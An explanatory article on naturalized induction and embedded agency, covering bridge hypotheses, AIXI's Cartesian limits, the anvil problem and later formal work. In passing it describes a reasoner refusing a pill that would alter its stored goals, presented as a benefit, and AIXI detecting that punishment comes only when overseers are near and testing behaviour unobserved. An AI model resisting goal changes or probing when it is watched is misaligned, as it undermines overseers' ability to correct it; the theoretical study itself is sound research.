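# How a reasoner can represent itself as a physical thing with parts: physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses

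## What it means for a reasoner to have parts

Induction means drawing general conclusions from limited data and using them to predict what comes next. People and computer programs both do it. The reasoner is a physical object, such as a brain or a circuit board, and it has parts, such as sensors, memory, and the nerves or wires between them. Those parts obey the same physical laws as everything else. *Naturalized induction* is the problem of designing a method of induction that takes this into account, so that a reasoner can treat its own sensing and concluding as ordinary events in the world it is trying to predict. The problem belongs to agent foundations, the theoretical study of good reasoning and choice for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. It is also close to an old question in the philosophy of mind, how experience relates to matter, but it doesn't require the reasoner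 to be conscious.

### Data in one format, hypotheses in another

A reasoner receives data in its own format. A computer receives a grid of numbers from a digital camera, and a person at a traffic light sees red. A theory of what the world consists of describes particles with positions, fields with values or, in a toy case, tiles with states, but not pixels or redness. Even if a reasoner's theory is correct in every detail, nobody can tell whether it predicted that the reasoner would see red until something connects arrangements of particles with seeing red. Comparing the two directly would be what programmers call a type error, like trying to subtract a word from a number.

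This would be a mere curiosity if learning did not run straight through the gap. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence, has the reasoner multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and then rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Under a hypothesis purely about particles, the data have no probability at all, high or low. So a full hypothesis needs two pieces. The *physical hypothesis* is a claim about what the world consists of, what state it is in and by what laws it changes. The *bridge hypothesis* is an uncertain, revisable claim about which physical states correspond to which experiences or computational states of the reasoner. Together they yield a number:

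P(data | physics, bridge) = Σ P(w | physics) × P(data | w, bridge)

The sum runs over every possible history w of the world. The first factor comes only from the physical hypothesis, and the second only from the bridge hypothesis. If the laws are deterministic, the starting state is definite, and the bridge is exact, only one history has nonzero probability, and the data are either certain or impossible.

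### Cai and its nine tiles

The standard toy case is Cai, an imaginary reasoner from the opening post of Rob Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* (2020). *Naturalized Induction* collects five posts he wrote for the forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014. Cai's only task is to predict the next colour in a series of cyans, yellows and magentas, which so far runs CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY.

Cai's physical hypothesis is that the world is a closed three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, black or gray, and it changes from one moment to the next by fixed laws that depend only on the tiles it shares an edge with. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the middle, so only four tiles can act on it directly, and it must infer anything it believes about the corners.

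Nothing in that description contains a colour. The bridge supplies it. Cai supposes that its experiences cycle through its neighbours in a fixed order (south, west, north, east) and that a black tile shows up as cyan, a white one as yellow and a gray one as magenta. Here is the bridge at work on one arrangement of the neighbours:

| Neighbour | State in the physical hypothesis | Predicted experience |
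|---|---|---|
| South | black | cyan |
| West | white | yellow |
| North | white | yellow |
| East | gray | magenta |

The prediction is CYYM, which matches the start of the series. If we keep the tiles the same but swap two entries in the bridge, so that black shows up as yellow and white as cyan, the prediction becomes YCCM, which the first colour refutes. The physics is the same in both cases, so the data always test the physical hypothesis and the bridge hypothesis together.

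There are also many possible pairs. Three tile states can be matched to three colours in 6 ways, and four directions can be ordered in 24 ways, which makes 144 bridges of this simple type alone. Some pairs of bridge and physics fit all sixteen colours but predict different colours for the seventeenth, so Cai can't choose between them just by waiting for more data.

The designers could try to settle the matter in advance by building in a *bridge axiom*, a bridge that the reasoner holds with certainty and never revises. Bensinger objects that the designers can't justify that certainty. They don't know the final theory of physics or exactly how the machine's perceptual states arise from its circuits, and the circuits may change.

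### A location is not yet a set of parts

Cai's model of the world includes a tile for Cai, but that tile has no internal parts. A single look at four neighbouring tiles, each with three possible states, can have 81 results, while Cai's own tile has only three states. It could not store the result of one look, let alone weigh hypotheses about sixteen looks. Either Cai's thinking happens somewhere off the grid, or the nine tiles are a crude summary of a much finer pattern.

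Bensinger (2014) concludes in *Bridge Collapse* that Cai needs hypotheses in which it is a fairly ordinary process under the same laws as everything else. It must "form and privilege physical hypotheses under which it has parts", and have bridge hypotheses that plausibly match those parts to its high-level computational states.

A *part* is a region or component of the hypothesised physical world that does some of the reasoner's work, such as a sensor, a memory or a motor. A *high-level computational state* is one that we describe by its role in a computation, whatever it consists of. For example, "this bit is 1" may describe a charge on a capacitor or a hole in a punched card. Getting from the charge to the bit requires a *coarse-graining*, a rule that replaces many fine-scale states with one larger-scale state. Billions of different arrangements of electrons all count as "charged". *Implementation*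 is the relation between a physical system and a computation it really carries out, as opposed to one it only seems to carry out under some contrived reading.

Besides linking colours to neighbouring tiles, the bridge can link a decision the reasoner notices itself making to the motor that carries it out, or a stored belief to a patch of memory. Even a reading of how much memory is in use is evidence that the world contains at least that much hardware running the reasoner.

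A reasoner can represent itself as having parts without knowing everything about itself. Its *self-model*, the portion of a hypothesis that describes the reasoner, is usually incomplete. In one of Bensinger's variants, Cai has a single sensor on its left side and a motor on its right, with neither on its top or bottom. Cai can work out that its perceptions correspond to the left side and its decisions to the right while knowing nothing about the wiring in between. This is enough for Cai to consider that something could hit it from above, where it has no sensor, and change it without Cai perceiving anything first. Cai couldn't represent that possibility if it modeled itself as one indivisible black tile.

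### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is one of two idealised methods that form the background to this topic. It predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. As Soares (2015) describes it in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, the method gives every program that a fixed universal computer can run a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. As bits arrive, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with them. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs whose next bit is 1. The number of bits needed to state a hypothesis in a fixed language is its *description length*. The method makes precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations, though what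 counts as short depends on the language. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, the predictions converge on the true probabilities. However, no computer can run the method, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows why better programming cannot help. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The method therefore serves as an ideal, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) still treats it as the limiting case of learning with unbounded computation.

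*AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter first described in 2000, adds action. In each cycle the agent sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, takes as hypotheses all programs that turn a series of actions into a series of observations and rewards, again with weight 2^(−ℓ). AIXI discards the programs that contradict its history so far. For each available action, it calculates the expected total reward up to some horizon, averaging over the remaining programs and assuming that it will also choose well later. It then takes the action with the highest total. Hutter gives arguments that this is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is incomputable. Hutter also constructed a bounded version, limited to programs of length l and running time t, but its computing time is of the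 order of t × 2^l, which is impractical for any l of interest.

### The reasoner outside the world

Hutter's model consists of two machines, an agent and an environment. One tape carries the agent's actions to the environment, and another carries perceptions back. Each machine also has its own work tape for computing, and Hutter calls the two work tapes "mutually inaccessible".

Bensinger renames the machines Alice (the agent) and Everett (everything else) and gives Alice four hypotheses about Everett: he always prints 0, he always prints 1, he copies her last bit, or he flips it. Each starts at 25 percent. When Alice prints a 1 and gets a 1 back, the first and last hypotheses are ruled out, and the other two rise to 50 percent each. A longer list would make Alice a better predictor, and if it included every program, she would be doing what AIXI does. But however long the list, every hypothesis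 on it is a rule for turning the bits she sends into the bits she receives, so none can describe Everett altering her work tape. Alice does have a bridge, but it is an axiom that a 0 from Everett is a perceived 0, a 1 is a perceived 1, and no other contact is possible.

A *Cartesian reasoner* has hypotheses that always place it outside the world, connected to it only by fixed input and output channels. The name comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and body act on each other but are distinct and could each exist without the other. A *naturalized reasoner* can treat its own computations, data and beliefs as processes in the world it is modelling. Adding detail to a Cartesian reasoner's hypotheses does not make it naturalized. One of Alice's programs might simulate an entire planet, including the computer she runs on, and print whatever that computer's camera registers (the printing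 step would be a bridge of sorts, mixed in with the physics). Her actions would still enter the simulation from outside, from a policy that nothing in the simulation could damage, even an anvil falling on the computer, which is the standard example.

Hutter does not dispute the label. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the original AIXI as "a Cartesian dualist" and compares it to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think the game is running him. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same comparison with a gamer named Alexei, who can regard himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom". Its other character, Emmy, can't see herself that way, because she lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same pieces as the rest of it.

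### Where the question came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed the question in 2013 as an open problem in "Friendly AI", his term for advanced AI that is safe and beneficial by design. He explained his thoughts and answered questions on Facebook, and Bensinger turned the material into essays. The essays are informal, and Bensinger wrote in 2014 that there was still no formal account of how bridge hypotheses should work, even in principle.

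Nate Soares of MIRI tried to specify what such an account would have to contain. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced his report that January as the fifth of six on the institute's research agenda. Soares starts from Solomonoff's problem, which is well defined because it has a definite set of possible environments, a way of scoring predictions, and a distribution that favours simple environments. All three become unclear once the environment computes the agent. The possible environments should presumably be those that contain the agent's algorithm, but Soares found no satisfactory definition of "contain". It is unclear how to score predictions when the environment can alter the agent's internals. And "simple" needs a new meaning if the environments are possible realities instead of programs.

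Later work has moved the agent at least partly inside the world it models. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes the agent, which has to predict its own actions along with its perceptions. That removes the assumption that actions come from outside the world, but the agent still can't tell from this alone which piece of matter is acting.

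For that, a reasoner needs the following, roughly in this order:

1. a form of hypothesis with room in it for the reasoner
2. a scale of description fine enough for the reasoner's computation to fit
3. a match between physical parts and computational states
4. a test that separates real matches from arbitrary ones
5. a prior over physical hypotheses and bridges together

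## Why a reasoner should favour hypotheses that contain it

Meeting those requirements is worthwhile only if a Cartesian reasoner does worse without them. Many people who believed that their minds were not physical still avoided dangers such as cliffs.

The case against Cartesian reasoners combines three separate claims. A reasoner must be able to express hypotheses in which it is a physical thing, because no evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis it can't state. It must give those hypotheses a reasonable share of the prior probability. And evidence must be able to make them more probable than their rivals while the reasoner still has time to act on them. A reasoner that meets only the first requirement can still fail badly. If it can represent its own death but gives it a probability of one in a trillion, it will behave much like a reasoner that can't represent its death at all.

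### What Alice cannot represent

Suppose Alice wants to receive as many 1s as possible. Both hypotheses that survived her first exchange with Everett predict a 1 whenever she prints a 1, so she should print 1 forever and never explore.

Within her model, nothing can go wrong with this plan. But Bensinger points out that if Alice is a real machine and Everett is the world around her, he can do more to her than send bits. He can alter her work tape, edit her source code or force her to halt. A pill might erase her memories, or she might fall into a volcano and be destroyed without ever receiving a single discouraging bit. None of her hypotheses covers these events. She also sees no reason to install a hardware upgrade that might let her weigh more hypotheses, because she can't represent herself becoming a better predictor.

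A naturalized reasoner can work out such dangers for itself. Bensinger imagines a Cai that wants as many gray tiles in the world as possible and has a bridge hypothesis linking its perceptions to the tile on its left side. If that tile breaks, Cai's beliefs will get worse, it will act on them, and the world will end up with fewer gray tiles. So Cai protects the tile, although no programmer told it to. By the same reasoning, it refuses a pill that would alter the part that stores its goals. Alice's programmers, by contrast, would have to foresee each danger and arrange for her to receive unwelcome bits whenever she came near it.

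*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) addresses the obvious repairs to AIXI. It is a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Three AIXI researchers commented on a draft.

One of the three researchers objected that AIXI can represent more than its critics say. Suppose that after cycle 718 a fault makes AIXI's command to stretch out its left arm move the right arm instead. To AIXI, this is a world in which that command has a different effect. If a program could compute the mix-up, AIXI has had a hypothesis describing it from the start. The same goes for a faulty camera. This seems right, so a Cartesian reasoner can learn about crossed wires, dead motors and dirty lenses. But it can't represent a change to whatever chooses its actions, because under every AIXI hypothesis all future commands come from AIXI's own unaltered calculation.

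AIXI considers only worlds whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than that, so, as Meulemans and colleagues note, its hypotheses exclude any world that contains an exact copy of it. Limiting the agent's computation doesn't solve the problem. Soares considers an inductor that uses only programs below a certain length and allows each at most t steps per turn. The inductor needs more than t steps per turn to run them all. Any world that contains it needs more than t steps too, so the inductor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

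In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia replies that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one, and that a small program can hold generalisations about a larger one. She has a point, since a naturalized reasoner will also have to rely on a rough model of itself. But even if AIXI forms a rough model of the hardware it runs on, nothing in its hypotheses can identify that hardware as the machine doing the reasoning.

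### The Heating Up game

Ordinary thinking can cause trouble for a Cartesian reasoner, not just rare events like death and brain surgery. Soares illustrates this with a game. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take action P, which gets it one prize, or action X, which cracks the box open and gets it all ten. Working out how to do X means reversing a hash (finding an input that produces a given scrambled output), which takes a great deal of computing. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes.

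| Action | Reward if the agent stays cool | Reward if it overheats |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| X | 10 | 0 |

If q is the probability that working out X overheats the agent, then X is worth 10 × (1 − q) on average, which beats a safe prize of 1 whenever q is below 0.9. But q depends on the agent's chips, its cooling and the algorithm it uses, so it isn't a property of the box. Even P is safe only if the agent picks it without too much thought, because an agent that overheats while deliberating gets nothing, even if it then takes P.

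Two agents can take the same action in front of the same box and get different rewards. In Hutter's model the environment receives only the agent's action, so Soares concludes that no environment in that model captures the game. Designers could add a temperature reading to the agent's observations, and a Cartesian agent might then notice that heat comes before lost prizes, but it still couldn't connect the heat to how long it had been thinking. The bounded version of AIXI also couldn't decide to think less, because it runs the same enormous search in every cycle, whichever action it takes. A reasoner that knows its computations happen in a particular piece of silicon has better options, such as computing in short bursts or cooling itself first.

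Although the box is contrived, the same situation can arise in practice. A battery-powered robot that spends an hour planning the shortest route to its charger may not have enough power left to get there.

### The anvil, step by step

Suppose that someone builds a machine powerful enough to run AIXI, gives it a robot body and rewards it for doing experiments. It has never dropped an anvil on its own head. Yudkowsky's anvil problem is that AIXI might do this just to see what happens. The argument goes like this:

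1. Let the shortest program that reproduces all of AIXI's data so far, and then keeps going, be n bits long. It has a weight of 2^(−n).
2. A program that reproduces the same data but halts when the anvil lands also needs an instruction to halt and a condition for when to do so. If these take k extra bits, it has a weight of 2^(−n−k).
3. The halting program therefore starts with 2^(−k) times the weight of the other. If k is 20, that is about one millionth.
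4. Both programs fit the past perfectly, so no past observation changes the ratio between them.
5. Only the anvil can tell them apart, and if the halting program is right, AIXI won't be there to update.

Rob admits that it is hard to say what AIXI expects instead of death. If AIXI has always been in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. Or it may predict that smashing the camera will get the lens out of the way and let it see better.

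One of Bensinger's readers asked why he was so convinced that the mistaken view of the world makes for a shorter program than the correct one. The question is a good one, because the shortest program that fits a robot's data might well simulate the laboratory in detail and print whatever the simulated camera chip registers. After the simulated anvil has crushed the simulated chip, such a program could print noise, a constant signal or nothing at all, depending on exactly how it reads the chip. The five steps show that a special rule for halting takes extra bits, but not that the shortest program without one predicts that the robot's data will continue as before.

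A Solomonoff inductor looks for the simplest program that sends it its data, so a rule for ending the data is an added complication. Bensinger proposes that it look instead for the simplest lawful world in which a reasoner with those data would arise. In such a world, certain circuits produce the reasoner's experiences, and anvils crush circuits, so the experiences stop without any special rule. A hypothesis in which the reasoner survived would need extra bits to exempt its experiences from laws that hold for everything else. This works only if the bridge hypothesis allows for there being no experience at all. Xia objects that nobody has shown mathematically that such a prior gives better results, and Rob calls this "a completely reasonable worry".

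Bensinger also distinguishes the anvil problem from Cartesianism. A dualist could believe, as Descartes did not, that mind and body always die together, so an agent that has learned to fear anvils may still be Cartesian.

### Adding death to the hypotheses

Xia's most direct repair is to let the programs print a third symbol, 2, which stands for DEATH, and to delete every program that prints anything else after a 2. Allowing programs that halt would have the same effect. Rob replies in *The Problem with AIXI* that AIXI could then represent death but would still give it almost no weight, because it has only ever seen 0s and 1s. Expecting a 2 would be like seeing 6, 4, 2 and expecting the next item to be PINEAPPLE.

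Xia's better example is a Solomonoff inductor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4. It will readily predict 2 and then zeros forever, which is close enough to death for practical purposes. Rob grants this but doubts that a robot's experience will follow such a tidy pattern before it dies. Every run of zeros the robot has seen eventually gave way to a 1, and every punishment stopped. Similarly, someone who gets burned and cut in bizarre ways while making toast doesn't conclude that the next attempt will end the universe.

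AIXI needs neither repair. The probabilities it gives to its possible next percepts (a percept is an observation plus a reward) can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. If a hypothesis gives 0.6 to one percept, 0.3 to another and 0 to the rest, the missing 0.1 is the probability that no percept will follow. AIXI's hypotheses can therefore assign a probability to death. Martin et al. prove that a reward-maximising agent acts exactly as if the missing 0.1 were the probability of entering a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 in every cycle. A researcher who commented on Bensinger's posts had argued much the same, that there is no real difference between no more observations and an endless black screen with a fixed reward.

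The proof implies that adding the same constant to every reward, which normally changes nothing, can determine whether an agent avoids death or seeks it. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst thing that can happen. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, death becomes the best thing that can happen, and an agent that knows its environment will move towards the anvil instead of away from it.

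A reasoner whose hypotheses allow for its death may also estimate the risk badly, and surviving near-misses can make its estimates worse. Martin and colleagues compare the true, risky world with a safe one that makes the same predictions, rescaled so that their probabilities sum to 1. Each time the agent survives a step with a 10 percent chance of death, the odds of the risky world against the safe one are multiplied by 0.9. Starting from even odds, they fall to about 1 to 8 after twenty such steps and about 1 to 194 after fifty. In the long run, AIXI becomes certain that it will survive the course it is actually on, whatever the true risk. It can keep believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it only if it never survives a risk of that kind.

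A naturalized reasoner would make the same mistake if it learned only from its own survival, because, like AIXI, it can't observe its own death.

### Training by punishment

Near-misses with effects that AIXI can perceive are more useful, and Xia proposes training AIXI with them. The programmers could lower AIXI's reward slightly as it begins to lift the anvil, and raise it each time it backs away from a volcano. They could stick a magnet on a fuse so that AIXI sees its right arm slow down. Xia expects that AIXI would eventually behave just like a naturalized reasoner, without anyone changing its hypotheses.

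Rob's objections are mostly practical. Some dangers give no warning. If AIXI's job is to cure cancer, the programmers can punish it for going anywhere near a cliff, but they can't do that if its job is to rescue mountain climbers. AIXI also learns only what its programmers think is deadly. If it expects them to overlook some exotic threat, it expects no punishment and has no reason to be careful. Small punishments also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and if AIXI suspects there is one, jumping to find out may be rational. A threat of punishment large enough to prevent this would have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could hope for, and fear of it might then dominate everything AIXI does. Worst of all, AIXI will notice that punishments arrive when human hands are close to the button. It can test what happens when nobody is there, and it will find that it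 isn't punished for approaching the edge.

Xia also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it fears returning there if its body is destroyed. Rob thinks such a large false belief would either affect the rest of AIXI's reasoning or be abandoned once AIXI tested it.

The AIXI researcher who gave the example of the switched arms was more hopeful about training. Adults use rewards and some deception to keep children away from danger, and AIXI may be easier to train than a teenager because it explores only as much as is strictly rational. The researcher doubted that this would work over very long periods. But any learner, human or not, may not know that an action is fatal before trying it, and knowing its own algorithm doesn't change that.

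A reader made the same point, saying that their own children would have made anvil-type mistakes long ago if their parents had not been watching. Bensinger agreed that a naturalized design isn't enough and that a learner also needs plenty of representative data. He added that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI could start without a conception of death and eventually arrive at one.

Human caution is weaker evidence for Rob's view than it seems. He takes the fact that people don't drop anvils on their heads as a sign that reasoning better than AIXI's is possible. But much of what keeps most people safe seems to be a built-in punishment signal, similar to what Xia recommends. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know they have bodies.

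### Wyeth's reply

Cole Wyeth has since argued that a small change to AIXI would let it pass something close to Bensinger's test. Wyeth says that Hutter always insisted AIXI would not drop the anvil, and that the two eventually traced their disagreement to a gap in AIXI's definition. The definition specifies what AIXI does only after histories it could have produced, which excludes any history containing an action it would never have chosen, for example because an engineer had put an electrode in its "brain".

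The obvious way to fill the gap is to have AIXI accept the recorded actions and choose well from then on. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller from a friend who has been playing a video game badly. The new player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's mistakes. Likewise, this AIXI learns nothing from the electrode about its own weak points, and Wyeth agrees that the anvil may destroy it.

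Wyeth's alternative ignores the record of actions. In every cycle, the agent uses its percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen at each step. Suppose it can also see its own body. When the engineer switches on the electrode, the agent calculates that it chose to move left and sees that it moved right. It can explain the mismatch with a hypothesis like the one about the switched arms, in which the world interferes with its commands. Wyeth proves that if something tampers with this agent's actions, the agent receives any given series of percepts with the same probability as an untampered AIXI would in a world that itself alters the effects of actions in the same way. In his view, the agent therefore deals optimally with any tampering that a program could compute.

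The engineers harmlessly interfere with the hardware several times, and the agent learns which physical events make its commands fail. It then needs only a small further step to infer that crushing the hardware with an anvil would make them fail permanently, perhaps with zero reward from then on.

This seriously weakens the claim that AIXI could never have a sound reason to avoid anvils. The agent can't believe that its choices come from the circuits, but it does believe that the circuits can interfere with its choices, and that is reason enough to protect them from anvils. The same reasoning doesn't extend to upgrades, because more computing power improves the choices themselves. Wyeth thinks that a practical approximation of his agent might regard its past mistakes as tampering and seek more computing power to prevent them, but he couldn't prove it. His theorem also assumes that the agent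 has a complete record of its percepts and recalculates correctly, and Alice's memory pill would damage both. The agent still needs careful engineers to give it its first lessons.

Critics have sometimes been too quick to assume failure in other cases as well. Wyeth and Hutter remark that people usually assumed without proof that AIXI would fail if it predicted its own actions along with its percepts. The failure they proved for such an agent arises when an adversary picks the actions.

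### Learning from similar minds

People can learn that anvils are dangerous by hearing what happened to somebody else, so they rarely need an electrode in the brain to find out. This is the best answer to the objection that no learner knows the danger of an action it hasn't tried, because many others may have tried it.

Rob's example in *The Problem with AIXI* is a hallucinogen he has never taken. He can observe how it affects other people's brains and behaviour. Because he takes himself to be like them, he can use the links he accepts between his own brain and experience to infer what they are experiencing, and from that what he would experience himself. AIXI could predict those other brains just as accurately, but it lacks the premise that it is one of them.

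One of Bensinger's readers wondered whether computable AIXI agents could learn this from their twins. Another replied that when one twin is destroyed, the other's input doesn't stop, and it just receives new data of the same kind as any other. The first reader then proposed putting several agents in a room with cameras and mirrors, and letting each plug into the others' streams of observations and rewards. After an anvil hits one, the rest plug into its streams and read garbage. They might reason that if they are computed in the same way, they should stay away from anvils.

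The readings would certainly help if the agent could suppose that the same kind of process produces its own data and its twin's, but making that supposition is the hard part. Wyeth suspects that even his version of AIXI couldn't conclude this just from seeing computers around it.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that supposition. Say that a reasoner has watched anvils hit 20 machines and that all 20 stopped working for good. If it began with no idea how often this happens, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next machine of that kind a 21 in 22 chance of stopping too, or about 95 percent. Let c be the reasoner's probability that it is itself a machine of that kind, and b its estimate of the danger if it is not. Then:

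P(the anvil stops me) = c × 21/22 + (1 − c) × b

With c at 0.9 and b at 0.001, the answer is about 0.86. The reasoner can raise c by examining its own casing, reading its manual or noticing that a magnet slows its arm just as it slows the other machines' arms. But if its hypotheses fix c at 0, the answer stays at 0.001 no matter how many machines it sees destroyed.

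## Choosing a form of hypothesis with room for the reasoner

A reasoner that has watched anvils hit twenty machines can infer that anvils endanger it too only if some of its hypotheses describe it as a machine. AIXI has no such hypotheses. Since 2012, researchers have proposed several other forms of hypothesis that place the agent closer to the world or inside it.

One way to compare forms of hypothesis is to ask whether they can describe the reasoner as made of something, and whether they can describe that something changing. The change has to affect whatever does the choosing. Crossed wires between a command and an arm don't count, because AIXI can already represent those.

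### The size problem

Soares points out that Solomonoff induction handles its environment by being larger than the environment. It contains every program, one of which is, by assumption, the real world. A reasoner inside the world can't do this, because the world contains the reasoner and much else.

Soares's bounded inductor has the same problem, which is why it rules out its own existence. Suppose it considers only programs shorter than 20 bits and runs each for at most 1,000 steps per turn. There are about a million such programs, so the inductor may need a billion steps per turn, while no world among its hypotheses takes more than 1,000. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't help, because the inductor may then need about 10^15. If l is the limit on program length in bits, the inductor needs roughly 2^l times as many steps as its hypotheses allow, whatever the step limit is.

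The argument assumes that a hypothesis must work out everything in the world step by step. People don't think about themselves this way. Someone can believe that they have a brain, that it uses energy and that it stops working without oxygen, and leave nearly everything else about it unspecified. A hypothesis like that fits easily into a small reasoner, but its predictions are hard to work out because the reasoner can't just run it and read off the next bit. Soares concludes that an embedded agent has to reason about environments it can't compute. This is reasoning under *logical uncertainty*, which means giving probabilities to the results of calculations one hasn't done, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7. He wrote in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory theory of such reasoning.

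### How much of itself a reasoner can know

Bensinger gave a more basic reason why Cai's self-model had to be incomplete. An agent that represented itself in full would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on forever. One of his readers called this "obviously false" and pointed to *quines*, programs that print their own source code without looking it up. A quine works like this instruction in English: write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the instruction itself, without an infinite regress.

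Another reader replied that a quine prints only its source code. It doesn't print the state of the machine's registers (the small stores of data a processor works on directly), the contents of main memory or the voltages in the circuits. A one-megabyte program on a computer with eight gigabytes of memory fills only about one part in 8,000 of that memory, and even the full contents of memory are a very crude summary of what the electrons are doing.

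If a machine is deterministic and nothing goes wrong, its code and a record of every input so far determine what is in its memory. A defender of quines could therefore answer that a program can have a short and, in a sense, complete description of its own memory. Wyeth's agent reconstructs its past choices in this way. But the program would have to carry out the reconstruction to learn the value of any particular bit, and the result would be wrong if a magnet or a cosmic ray had flipped a bit. A naturalized reasoner needs to think about exactly these kinds of changes.

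Measurement can't close the gap completely either. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, explains that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system, so some different states of the whole leave the observer in the same state, and it can't tell them apart. For example, if four bits of a ten-bit system make up the observer, the system has 1,024 possible states and the observer has 16, so each state of the observer is compatible with 64 states of the whole. The same counting applies to a computer that uses part of its memory to model the entire machine.

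*Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) describes a deterministic toy world of classical particles in which the observer is a physical system like any other. The observer has direct access to its pointer's position but not its momentum. When it measures an object's position, the interaction adds that position to the pointer's and subtracts the pointer's momentum from the object's. Suppose the object has position 5 and momentum 2, and the pointer starts at position 0 with momentum 3. Afterwards the pointer correctly shows 5, but the object's momentum has become −1. The observer can't correct for this change because it doesn't know the pointer's momentum. It could use a second pointer to measure that momentum beforehand, but doing so would shift the first pointer by the second's unknown momentum, so the first would no longer start at a known position.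 Each further pointer would have an unknown momentum too, so adding more doesn't remove the problem.

In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) give the observer a record of its complete physical state. If it still has only partial information about how its measuring equipment started out, a repeatable measurement (one that would give the same result again) can reveal at most half of the object's variables. The observer's blindness to its own momentum therefore doesn't fully explain the limit.

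The limit disappears if the observer has complete information about the equipment's starting state, even if its record is only partial. An observer made of two particles that records only their positions can then learn the exact position and momentum of a third particle. Those two recorded positions still can't specify the observer's own state, which takes four numbers. But no process in this world can turn poorly known equipment into well-known equipment, so the observer must have the information from the start. It must also know how the interaction works before it can learn anything about the object from its record. Gonda and colleagues assume that the observer has this knowledge, and the assumption is something like a bridge axiom.

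A reasoner can still have a useful self-model. It can know its source code, where its sensors are, how much heat it gives off and which laws its parts obey, and it can examine one part closely while ignoring the others. But it can't have a complete, current picture of its physical state, and it can't rule out hidden faults, since some faulty states may look the same from the inside as healthy ones. A good form of hypothesis therefore has to let the reasoner leave most of its physical state unspecified.

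### An agent on the environment's tape

In Hutter's model, the environment can't reach the agent's work tape. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove this protection in two steps. They first let the agent and the environment share storage, and then have the environment carry out all of the agent's computations. According to their abstract, the environment can also modify the agent and limits it in time and space. In the most extreme version, as Wyeth and Hutter summarise it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape.

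The anvil is easy to describe in this form, as an event in the environment that scrambles those bits. The Heating Up game is easy to describe too, because an environment that does the agent's computing can also produce heat in proportion to that computing.

Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a machine with several tapes, one of them reserved for the agent. In a Facebook discussion, people asked Yudkowsky why their work hadn't already solved his problem. He answered that, as far as he could tell from the equations, he would still regard it as basically Cartesian, because it lets the environment modify the agent but still treats the two as distinct.

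He is right that a reserved tape reveals the agent's location, and that real matter has no such label. However, Orseau and Ring offer the picture only as a convenience, and an agent that the world can rewrite is already very different from AIXI, even if it is labelled.

Soares's objection seems more serious. The account requires the human designers to supply a probability distribution, ρ, that describes how the environment behaves. They can then ask which program would do best if they placed it in the world. That is a reasonable question for designers, but answering it requires beliefs that an embedded reasoner would have to learn. The form passes the test, but the hypotheses belong to the designers and not to the agent. Wyeth and Hutter worry instead that the most extreme version assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

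Giving such hypotheses to the agent itself creates a new problem. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) introduced work by Benja Fallenstein and Soares on self-modifying agents that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, some simple approaches let an agent put off an important task forever, because each version can trust the next one to do it.

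### Botworld

Soares and Fallenstein also built a world for studying agents of this kind. MIRI released it as Botworld 1.0. It is a cellular automaton like Cai's, a grid that changes by fixed rules, and its robots carry their own computers. According to *Exploring Botworld*, the full printout for a cell lists details such as each robot's colour, action, speed and number of registers, and the display marks the cells where a robot was created, inspected or destroyed.

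In an online discussion of AIXI, one participant used Botworld to construct a problem that AIXI fails. Two robots stand in neighbouring cells. The right robot has a valuable item, and the left robot needs the right robot to move left. The right robot waits until a visitor has been in its cell for two turns, then reads the visitor's program. It moves left only if that program is the smallest one that never does anything. The left robot can therefore win only by moving right and overwriting itself with the do-nothing program. If a bounded AIXI controls the left robot, it will find that this plan scores best, but it will only imitate the plan's behaviour by moving right and sitting still. Its registers will still contain AIXI, so the right robot won't move.

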